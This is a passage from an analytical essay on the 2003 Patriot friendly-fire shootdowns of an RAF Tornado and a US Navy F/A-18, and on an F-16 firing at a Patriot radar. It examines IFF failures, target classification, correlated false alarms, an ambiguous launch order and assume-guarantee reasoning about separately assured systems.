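The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq on the night of 22 March 2003. Air traffic control had cleared it to land, according to an analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 02:48 local time on 23 March. He and the navigator died instantly, and neither had started to eject.

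The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An IFF query to the track brought no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense. The Tornado crew had flown the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, and the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

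The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's six-page summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. According to its introductory web page, *Military aircraft accident summary*, officials write these documents for Parliament in non-technical language after a full board of inquiry. The summary explains well what went wrong but gives few numbers. McCarthy (2013) relies largely on this summary in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, so the thesis is more useful for its reasoning than for new facts.

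### A fault the crew could not see

The Royal Air Force had three chances to catch the IFF fault. Ground crew tested Mode 4 before engine start, and it worked, but procedures did not require them to test the other modes. A unit armed with Rapier, a short-range air defense missile, regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and logged no fault. In flight, the navigator checked the IFF switches at the proper times.

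The inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and the possibility that the navigator had turned the equipment off, by accident or on purpose. It considered a power supply failure the most likely explanation, and found that the cockpit might give no warning of certain power failures.

None of the three checks was well suited to finding such a fault. A test on the ground cannot detect a failure that happens later, and switches can be set correctly while the equipment behind them has no power. Of the three, only the Rapier unit could have tested the aircraft in the air, but it did not report ZG710 at all. A blank log could mean that the aircraft had replied correctly. As McCarthy points out, it could also mean that the unit never queried the aircraft, overlooked the missing reply, or had a fault in its own equipment. The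 airfield's procedure allowed a missing report to count as a correct reply, and the battery's computer treated a missing reply as evidence of a hostile aircraft, but neither inference was safe.

McCarthy also asks why nobody noticed the lack of IFF replies later in the flight, since air traffic controllers or an AWACS crew would normally query an aircraft entering controlled airspace. The answer is not in the public documents. The question matters because a crew could follow the procedures for failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. Even then they might have had trouble, because the inquiry found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

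### A battery without its communications equipment

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had both voice and data links. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation. The crew were defending ground troops against missile attack, and they could still fire in self-defense.

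Because the equipment was missing, the crew lacked other units' information about the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought that with a wider picture they would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. This is plausible because, according to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew who knew that two Tornados were returning together, and could see one of them replying, would have had good reason to doubt that the second object was a missile.

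The crew probably could not have had the track identified by voice call in time. McCarthy argues that the relay was too slow for them to describe the track, wait for headquarters to identify it, and get an answer within the minute they had. He also believes that commanders deliberately accepted the battery's isolation because the troops at Camp Doha in Kuwait needed protection. That inference is reasonable, but the Ministry of Defence's summary does not record who made the decision or whether anyone considered the risk to friendly aircraft.

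The battery also had no codes for Mode 1, which McCarthy calls a double-check on Mode 4. The inquiry concluded that the lack of these codes made the accident more likely, and thought the poor connection to headquarters might have made them harder to receive. McCarthy explains that the data link normally carries such setup information, so without the link the crew would have had to get the codes some other way and type them in.

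This is harder to accept if the inquiry was right about the power supply, because loading the codes would have made no difference if ZG710's transponder had no power. The codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4. The inquiry did not prove a power failure, and it could reasonably list the missing codes as a risk factor. But Mode 1 and Mode 4 are not independent proofs of identity, because both depend on the same transponder.

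Planning could have kept the Tornado, ZG710, away from the battery. The air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defenses, while the land commander at Camp Doha had operational command of the US Army's missile units. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but the published procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions or the areas their missiles were likely to cover. The inquiry thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if they had.

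### How a missing reply helped to make the aircraft a missile

Patriot's computer counted a missing IFF reply among the signs of a missile. This made some sense, because an anti-radiation missile does not carry a friendly transponder, so a track that gives a valid reply is not one. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from ZG710 would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

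The trouble is that silence does not prove the reverse. With no reply to rule out a missile, the classification depended on the remaining characteristics, chiefly the flight profile, and there the criteria were very broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. ZG710 met them as it began its descent. (McCarthy describes a steep "combat landing", but the Ministry of Defence mentions only that the pilot had begun to descend and was following the published procedures.)

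The same fault therefore removed the proof that the aircraft was friendly and supplied part of the evidence that it was a missile. The missile classification also changed what the crew were allowed to do. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, and if the computer had classified ZG710 as an aircraft of unknown identity, the crew would normally have needed outside permission to fire. Because it was classified as an anti-radiation missile, they could fire under the self-defense rule. According to The Cove, the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which permits firing only at targets identified as hostile. The missile classification was enough to meet that condition.

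The crew's IFF query wasn't much of a safeguard either. In the Ministry of Defence's account, the missile symbol appeared before the query. But a missing reply was one of the criteria for that symbol, so the system had presumably queried the track already, and The Cove describes the crew as interrogating it again. A second query can help if terrain or interference blocked the first reply, but not if the transponder has no power. The crew probably took the second missing reply as confirmation of the symbol, although the first had helped to produce it.

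The inquiry wanted the criteria to be "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. But Patriot units deploy all over the world, and criteria that cover only the expected weapons might miss an unexpected one, with fatal results for the battery. McCarthy therefore warns against making the criteria too narrow as well as too broad. He thinks headquarters could have sent the battery narrower criteria by voice and the crew could have entered them by hand.

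In hindsight, narrower criteria would have sacrificed little protection. Hawley (2007) reviewed how the Army had handled the human side of the system in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the main combat phase. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so none was against a real anti-radiation missile. Planners could not have known this in March 2003, but they had intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and the criteria in the computer did not reflect it.

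Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the shootdown had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and that crew training had not included this information. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre as saying that testers had found the specific risk of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, which Hawley attributes to classification and identification problems in the automatic mode.

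### The minute before firing

The Cove states, without a reference, that three minutes passed between the missile classification and the aircraft's destruction. The Ministry of Defence's figure of about one minute covers only the decision, so the two may be compatible. The inquiry also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have stopped treating the aircraft as a missile once it changed course or leveled off.

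An anti-radiation missile keeps heading for the radar, but an aircraft on its way to an airfield eventually has to turn, level off or slow down, and then it stops looking like a missile. Waiting would have given the crew the only evidence they could have obtained on their own that did not depend on a transponder, a code or a data link.

But waiting was dangerous if the missile was real, because the crew were close to its target. A sensible procedure would have specified how much of the minute they could safely spend watching the track. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.

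### What the two countries blamed

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its missile classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, autonomous battery operation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the routing and control of aircraft, and the orders and instructions. When the summary came out on 14 May 2004, a junior defense minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He said the rules of engagement were too weak to keep a friendly aircraft without working IFF from being classified as a missile.

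The US military issued a shorter public account the same day. In it, US Central Command said the aircraft was misidentified because its transponder had failed (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It also said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

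These accounts agree about the crew and the transponder but differ in how much they leave out. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but tighter criteria or a short delay before firing would probably have saved it too. The American version takes for granted that Patriot would treat silence as hostile, and that reaction turned an equipment fault into a shootdown. However, the news report is only a few sentences long, and the investigation behind it may well have gone further.

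### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and judged its missile defense favorably. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

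It also counted three fratricide incidents: the Tornado, the F/A-18, and a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. *Machine Failing* identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and says that a Patriot radar had locked on to it. Nobody was hurt. Pilots already disliked flying where Patriot units were operating, because the radars locked on to them so often. The F-16 incident brings the article's count to three friendly-fire cases in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, compared with Hawley's two in 11, or 18 percent.

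The Board was cautious about exact causes, for which it often lacked data, but it identified three shortfalls.

The first was Mode 4, which "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. This makes the Tornado's failure to reply look less like a freak event, although a power failure in one aircraft may not be typical of Mode 4's wider problems.

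The second shortfall was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis system lacked the links and overall design needed to exchange data and match up their tracks routinely, although people tended to assume they were doing so. A battery could be "very much alone", and its connection to its own battalion was sometimes weak. The battery that shot down ZG710 was an extreme case, but even with full equipment it evidently would not have had all the information that other units had.

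The Board's remaining criticism was that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. The system worked largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack. In 30 days it dealt with nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, a ratio the Board rounded to 4,000 to one. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were almost 2.5 million possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft (the Board's own estimate was "in the millions"), so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

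### What the 4,000-to-1 ratio does to an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how much this ratio matters. The rule starts with the odds before any evidence and multiplies them by how much more likely each piece of evidence is for a missile than for a friendly aircraft:

odds of a missile = prior odds × P(silent | missile) / P(silent | friend) × P(profile | missile) / P(profile | silent friend).

The error rates here are invented for illustration. Suppose the prior odds are 1 missile to 4,000 friendly aircraft, every missile is silent and fits the missile profile, and 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply. Silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it raises the odds that a track is a missile from 1:4,000 to 1:40. A crew that fired at every silent track would hit 40 friendly aircraft for each missile.

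If 1 percent of friendly aircraft also match the missile profile, independently of whether they reply, then a match multiplies the odds by another 100. The odds become 2.5 to 1 in favor of a missile, or about a 71 percent chance. Requiring both signs is much better than relying on silence alone, but 1 percent of 1 percent of 41,000 sorties is still about four friendly aircraft that the system would misclassify as missiles.

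The table below applies these rates to the whole war, counting each sortie once. The ratio of 1 to 4,000 implies about ten missiles, close to the actual total of nine. The last two rows drop the assumption that the errors are independent.

| Tracks that remain | Missiles | Friendly aircraft | Odds, missile to friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 41,000 | 1 to 4,000 |
| Silent | 10 | 410 | 1 to 40 |
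| Silent and matching the profile, errors independent | 10 | 4 | 2.5 to 1 |
| The same, if 10% of silent friends match | 10 | 41 | 1 to 4 |
| The same, if all silent friends match | 10 | 410 | 1 to 40 |

In the independent case, a crew facing one alarm would be right more often than not to believe it, and they have a minute to decide while their own lives seem to be at stake. But if every crew believes its alarms, the coalition loses about four aircraft in a month. Better judgment by crews cannot entirely solve this as long as they see only the symbol and the missing reply. They need another source of evidence, or the system needs lower error rates.

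The starting odds also overstate the chance that an alarm is a real missile. The Board's nine enemy missiles were all ballistic, whereas the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq had fired one anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery during the war, the odds in the independent case would have been about 1 to 4, so about four alarms in five would have been friendly aircraft. This gives the inquiry's complaint about worldwide criteria a second justification, because criteria broad enough to catch weapons the enemy may not have also match more friendly aircraft.

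Dependence between the two errors increases the number of misclassified friends, as the table shows. If a silent friend has a 10 percent chance of matching the profile instead of 1 percent, the number rises from four to 41. If every silent friend matches, the profile adds no information. There are ordinary reasons to expect some dependence. An aircraft descending toward its base has been in the air longer than one that has just taken off, so its IFF has had more time to fail. Returning aircraft also follow published procedures, so those that resemble missiles will tend to do so repeatedly at the same place. An average error rate of 1 percent across Iraq and Kuwait could hide a much higher rate on a particular approach near a particular battery. On such an approach, a working transponder might be almost the only thing that keeps the battery from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile.

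Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Under the independent assumptions, the missile symbol already includes the missing reply, and the odds are 2.5 to 1 once it appears. Treating a second unanswered query as new evidence would multiply the odds by 100 again, to 250 to 1. If the transponder is dead, the correct odds are still 2.5 to 1, because an aircraft that didn't reply to the first query was certain not to reply to the second.

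Waiting, by contrast, adds information. Suppose nine in ten misclassified aircraft turn or level off enough to lose the missile classification within half a minute, while every real missile keeps coming. The expected number of friendly aircraft still classified as missiles falls from about four to 0.4, and the odds that any remaining track is a missile rise to 25 to 1. These figures are invented too, but they show why the inquiry's remark about a short delay deserves as much attention as the transponder.

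The real rates are not public. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, as are the Army inquiry reports from which Hawley quotes. Nobody has published how many other aircraft briefly appeared as missiles and changed course before a crew fired, so the fact that only one friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and shot down does not establish that misclassification was rarer than in the example.

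## Agreeing reports and an ambiguous order: the F/A-18 shot down in 2003

The battery that shot down the Tornado was almost cut off from other units. Ten days later, Patriot crews who could compare what they saw shot down a US Navy F/A-18. They were all making the same mistake, and because their reports agreed, they became more confident that they were right.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission on 2 April 2003. Just after midnight, he and a second F/A-18 were near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division on its way to Baghdad. White radioed that he could see two missiles launch, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. This account comes from his father, who relayed what Navy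 officials had told him in a May 2003 press report included on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004).

There are two main explanations of why the battery fired. One is from US Central Command, which released a summary of its investigation in December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the summary's contents. The other is from Hawley, who studied both Patriot shootdowns for the Army in 2004. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) fills some of the gaps between them. Riggs reported for a Texas television station after spending weeks with the battalion involved, but he had left before 2 April and relies on unnamed Army sources for that night.

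### A jet mistaken for a missile, or no missile at all

In Central Command's version, one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control center, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, detected the jet and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The three groups of operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing one hostile missile, and the control center ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster ballistic missile.

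Hawley believes the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. A radar detects echoes of its own pulses, so energy from another transmitter can look like an object where there is none. In his account, the battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor's seeker found White's jet nearby instead. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest Patriot missile, which uses its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit. According to Riggs, their screens showed that they had destroyed an incoming missile, and they were euphoric.

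In the first fault, the radar detects a real object but the computer misclassifies it, as happened with the Tornado. In the second, the track doesn't correspond to a real object, so correcting the classification rules might not help.

The evidence does not clearly favor either account. The federal court order *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) mentions an Army conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance, which supports Hawley. But Hawley wrote in his 2007 review that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. Riggs's sources also describe the other F/A-18 changing from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on a different battery's screen. If the interference had nothing to do with the aircraft, it would be odd for missile tracks to coincide with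 both jets in the pair on the same night.

Interference may have corrupted the tracks of real aircraft, which would make both accounts partly right. Nobody has published the radar data that would show whether this happened.

### The false tracks before 2 April

Since before the invasion, the battalion had been seeing missiles that did not exist. Riggs was in its operations center in Kuwait as soldiers watched what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

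False tracks of both kinds kept appearing. Some were friendly aircraft, but more matched no real object. An officer wrote daily reports on them for higher command, and the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

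Other units had useful experience that did not reach the battalion. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, and an internal Army report that Riggs quotes concluded that sharing this experience could have minimized the problem. An Army information paper by a Major Douglas, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), also lists the failure to pass information between Patriot sites about anomalies. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot units had targeted friendly aircraft before the war, twice in a March 2000 exercise and again, in simulation, in April 2002.

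By April the crews knew that a missile symbol could be false. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol for White's jet differed from the false ones the crews had seen because it indicated that several batteries were tracking the same missile. It also came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at Echo Battery, the unit that fired. The crews had probably come to treat agreement between batteries as evidence that a missile was real, which was reasonable if the false tracks arose separately in each radar.

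### What a second report adds

The weight the batteries' agreement deserved depends on why both might be wrong. This example uses the starting odds from the previous section, 1 missile to 4,000 friendly aircraft. The other figures are invented. In the example, a battery always reports a missile when there is one, and falsely reports one for 1 friendly aircraft in 100.

The first battery's report is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it raises the odds of a missile from 1:4,000 to 1:40. If the second battery's errors are independent of the first's, its report multiplies the odds by another 100, to 2.5:1. But if the same interference fools both radars, the second will report a missile whenever the first does, whether or not there is one. Its report then adds nothing, and the odds stay at 1:40.

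Real cases may fall in between. Let *s* be the share of the first battery's false reports that have a cause which also fools the second. The second report then multiplies the odds by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01).

| Share of false reports with a common cause | Second report multiplies the odds by | Odds, missile to friend | Chance of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 1 to 4.4 | 19% |
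| 50% | 2 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 40 | 2% |

Even a 10 percent share makes the object more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. The operators could not have known which row applied to them, because two agreeing reports look the same in all four.

Central Command listed three groups of operators who agreed, but one of them, the control center, had no radar of its own and marked the track as a missile after a battery had reported one. Anyone who counted the center's report as a third independent one would have put the odds of a missile at 250 to 1, which is 10,000 times too high if all the reports had one cause. The second battery's crew may not have judged the track independently either, because the center's missile label may already have been on their screens. The launch and impact points deserve similar caution, since a computer estimates them from the track and they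 would be false if the track was.

The batteries' errors may have been related, since the batteries used the same kind of radar and classification software and were watching the same patch of sky. Raytheon's lawyers, citing a declaration by a Fischetti, evidently the battalion commander, said the Army had also deployed the batteries in a "novel and untried configuration". If that configuration caused the radars to interfere with one another, the interference could have led the batteries to make matching reports, but no public source establishes that this happened.

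Agreement between two radars is good protection against a broken part or a bad setting in one of them, because the other probably does not have the same fault. But it does little to guard against problems caused by their shared design or surroundings, and by April the false tracks were too widespread to be the fault of one bad radar.

A different kind of sensor could have helped more. An AWACS was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly, according to a Navy letter that Raytheon's lawyers cited in court. If a report of a friendly aircraft at the track's position was 100 times as likely when no missile was there, such a report would have cut even the 2.5 to 1 odds of a missile back to 1 to 40. But the Army had not integrated Patriot with the rest of the air defense system, so the crews apparently did not have that information when they needed it.

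Patriot crews had less outside information about ballistic missiles and would mostly have had to check a detection with other Patriot crews. Douglas thought Patriot would probably be the only system to detect Iraq's short-range missiles, yet he complained that nobody had emphasized connecting it to the joint data network in Kuwait. He also listed a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over Link 16.

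### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The crews' confidence explains why they believed in the missile. In Hawley's account, it took a misunderstood order to fire at it.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery engaged it. They left the batteries in automatic mode, which they needed against ballistic missiles, but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify a target and plan an engagement, but it could not launch a missile until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

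On the night of 2 April, the tactical director in the control center saw the missile track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted the batteries to prepare in case they had to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified the track as one. Once a launcher was ready, the system could fire without a further order, and the first available launcher engaged the target.

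The table gives the result of each combination of mode and launcher state when the computer has classified a track as a ballistic missile.

| Operating mode | Launcher state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch until an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch unless an operator stops it |

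The order moves a battery from standby to ready. In semi-automatic mode, the operator still decides whether to fire, which seems to be what the director intended. In automatic mode, the same order starts an attack. Previously, the mode had determined whether a person had to approve a launch. The new procedure used standby as a safeguard instead, so ordering a battery to "ready" now released a missile, although it still sounded like an order to prepare.

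Repeating the order back would not have exposed the misunderstanding, because the battery's crew could have repeated every word correctly and brought their launchers to ready as instructed. When the F-15 pilots misunderstood each other in 1994, the words "tally two" left out the type of helicopter, so asking for that detail might have cleared things up. The 2003 order had no missing detail that either side would have thought to ask about. The director could have avoided the problem by having the batteries switch to semi-automatic mode first, or by explicitly telling them not to fire.

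It is debatable whether this counts as an interface failure in the narrow sense, where each side would pass an honest check. The battery followed the order as worded. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that his batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant for launchers on standby. Not knowing would be a serious lapse, but forgetting would be easier to excuse, because the procedure was at most ten days old and he had seconds to act. Either way, the procedure required the person giving the order to remember a setting on somebody else's console, and forgetting it would lead to a launch.

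*Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, says that standby became standard practice in some units "following the OIF fratricides" (OIF was the American name for the 2003 invasion). The plural could mean that the practice began only after White's death, in which case it cannot explain his death. But Hawley's 2017 account is more specific and says the practice began after the Tornado was shot down, so the plural is probably just loose wording. In the 2011 article, Hawley calls standby "not a good solution" for preventing automatic launches.

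Riggs's version also supports the later account. His sources said that an officer in the control center ordered Echo Battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which "cocked the gun" and set off an automated launch of two missiles. This is weaker support than an independent account would give, because some of the same people may have spoken to both Riggs and Hawley. The battalion was based at Fort Bliss, Texas, where Hawley's team did its interviews.

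### The checks that were left

Patriot operators could "amplify" a track to call up more detailed information about it, including its speed. A ballistic missile might travel at three times the speed of sound, so if the track followed the F/A-18, its speed should have distinguished the jet from a missile. If the track was a phantom, the displayed speed might also have been false.

In the Navy's letter of August 2003, the commander of US naval forces in the region wrote that the tactical director had apparently failed to amplify the track before the launch, and that this violated the air commander's special instructions. According to Riggs, the missiles were already leaving the launchers before anyone could check the data, which may be why the track was not amplified. The two accounts are consistent if the director expected to have time for the check after giving his order, as he would have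 had in semi-automatic mode.

The operators could also have stopped the missiles in flight. According to the letter, a "hold fire" order makes them self-destruct and works until the moment of interception, and the crew apparently failed to notice that the target was taking evasive action, which a ballistic missile would not do. An Army board of inquiry also concluded that there was enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement. Hawley dismisses this conclusion as hindsight bias. White had less than ten seconds between seeing the launch and the impact. In that time, the director would have had to realize that missiles he had not meant to fire were in the air, doubt a track that several batteries had confirmed, and give the hold-fire order.

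IFF probably gave White little protection. Raytheon's lawyers suggested that he might not have switched his transponder on. The AWACS was tracking him as friendly, which is some evidence that he had, though its crew could have identified him by other means. According to the May 2003 press report, Patriot does not check for an IFF reply from a track it has identified as a missile, since missiles have no transponders. This cannot be true of every kind of missile, because the crew who shot down the Tornado did query a supposed anti-radiation missile. If it is true of ballistic missiles, a working transponder would not have saved White once the computer had classified his aircraft as one.

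Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time than Echo Battery when the second F/A-18 appeared on its screen as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and they did not fire. The sources are anonymous, but if their account is accurate, it is the best evidence that the check worked when officers had time for it. It would also mean that Alpha's launchers were not both ready and in automatic mode, since otherwise the system would have fired while the officers were still examining the data.

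The following day, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its crew had lost contact with the control center and had authority to fire on their own, as had the battery that shot down the Tornado. They no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

### Whether anyone ordered the launch

Central Command and Hawley disagree on whether the control center meant to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the center ordered a launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director ordered the launchers made ready and did not intend the launch that followed. The disagreement may be partly about wording. Hawley himself calls the order tantamount to an order to engage, and an investigator who knew that the batteries were in automatic mode could have recorded it as one. That would describe the order's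 effect correctly but omit the misunderstanding. The difference still matters because an intended launch and an accidental one call for different remedies. Hawley's version has the advantage of explaining why the second look never took place.

Recordings might have settled the matter, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. They had a long history of breaking down, and spares were scarce.

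The accounts of discipline also differ. Hawley says the Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Both statements can be true, since a board only recommends. General John Abizaid, who led Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, and the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

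White's widow, Akiko Ohata White, sued Raytheon, alleging that a Patriot malfunction had caused her husband's death. Raytheon replied that the Army had known Patriot's ability to identify targets was limited, had decided what limits were acceptable, and had gone to war with the system anyway. By this argument, Patriot could have misidentified the jet while still meeting its specification. Raytheon also blamed the Army's operators, and its lawyers cited the Navy's letter to support that claim. Most of the public detail about missed checks therefore comes from Raytheon's defense, which quoted the Navy's criticism of the Army.

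In December 2008 Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the family's lawsuit against Raytheon, so no court tested the family's claims. The Secretary of the Army had claimed a state secrets privilege over Patriot's identification software and the battery's rules of engagement. Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

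The Defense Science Board had better access to information than the public, yet it cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. That caution applies here. The Board's list of briefings includes an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 case in March 2004, almost a year after the shootdown. The ambiguous order is the most convincing explanation available for the launch, but it rests largely on Hawley's word and Riggs's anonymous sources.

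### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

Between the two shootdowns, an F-16 pilot about 30 miles south of Najaf made the same kind of mistake and fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar.

Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that Central Command announced the incident on Tuesday, 25 March, and said it had happened on Monday, 24 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* also gives that date. Other reports put the incident either one or two days after the Tornado shootdown. Both intervals lead to 24 March, because the Tornado was lost on 22 March GMT, or 23 March local time. The Salt Lake Tribune implies 27 March, but this is weak evidence because it also misdates the Tornado's loss to 25 March.

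The pilot knew that a radar had locked on to him but probably did not know whose it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have taken it for an Iraqi missile radar and that he "did the right thing". IFF would have been little help in identifying the radar, because a battery's equipment sends the query and an aircraft's equipment replies. The pilot had to judge the radar by its behavior, and a Patriot radar behaves like an enemy radar when it is preparing to engage a friendly aircraft.

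It is less clear why the radar locked on. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but gives no source. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) cites an unnamed defense official who offered a simpler reason for the crew's escape, which was that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

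Several pilots dealt with a Patriot lock another way, according to Lambeth, a historian quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. They released chaff (strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard, and called the AWACS to get the battery to break its lock. The call had to go through other people before it reached the battery, and a pilot who believed an enemy missile was about to launch had good reason not to wait for an answer.

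## Whether separate assurance was to blame

The armed forces approved these systems one at a time. Assurance is the evidence and review by which people judge a system fit for use, and the fighters, helicopters, missile batteries and radar aircraft in the three shootdowns each had their own. Investigators later found mismatches between them, so it is natural to blame the separation. The full argument has four premises:

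1. Each system largely worked as its specification required.
2. Each specification rested on assumptions about neighboring systems.
3. Some of those assumptions were false.
4. Nobody's analysis covered the assumptions together.

The evidence does not show that more careful checks on each system alone would have saved none of the 29 people who died. The argument for that conclusion is that every system would have passed. It is certainly right that some assumptions were false, but its other premises are all too strong, and in the Patriot cases people had already found several of the faults and had not fixed them.

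### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The argument resembles assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that computer scientists developed in the early 1980s for proving that programs work correctly when they run side by side. Checking the combination directly is often impractical, since two programs with 1,000 possible states each can have a million states together. An engineer instead states what each program needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what it will do if it gets that (the guarantee). The engineer proves each program's guarantee separately, then checks that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions.

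In symbols, ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ means that part *M* delivers guarantee *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption *A*. Suppose engineers have proved both of these:

⟨*A*₁⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*₁⟩ and ⟨*A*₂⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*G*₂⟩

To conclude that the two parts work together, they still have to show that *G*₁ implies *A*₂ and that *G*₂ implies *A*₁. If either implication fails, both proofs can be correct without showing that the parts work together.

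In the Tornado case, the transponder's maker could guarantee that it would reply to a valid query as long as it had power and the right keys. Patriot's classification was safe only if friendly aircraft always replied, even when a transponder had no power, which the guarantee did not cover. An engineer who examined only the transponder or only Patriot might see nothing wrong.

Separate assurance is harder when two parts depend on each other. If each part is guaranteed to behave well only as long as the other does, both can misbehave without violating either guarantee. A proof that both behave well therefore needs a starting point. Usually the engineer shows that both parts behave well at first, and that each continues to do so as long as the other has behaved well up to that moment. Patriot had a circular dependence of this kind with no starting point. Its developers counted on the crews to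 catch the computer's misclassifications, while the Army trained the crews to trust the computer.

Military operations lack formal proofs, but anyone can make the comparison informally by listing what each side assumes and finding out who has promised it. The table gives one broken assumption from each shootdown.

| Shootdown | Who or what relied on it | Assumption | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
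| Black Hawks, 1994 | F-15 pilots | No coalition aircraft enters the zone before the fighters have swept it | The helicopters had an official exemption |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's classification software | Friendly aircraft answer IFF queries | The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF had lost power |
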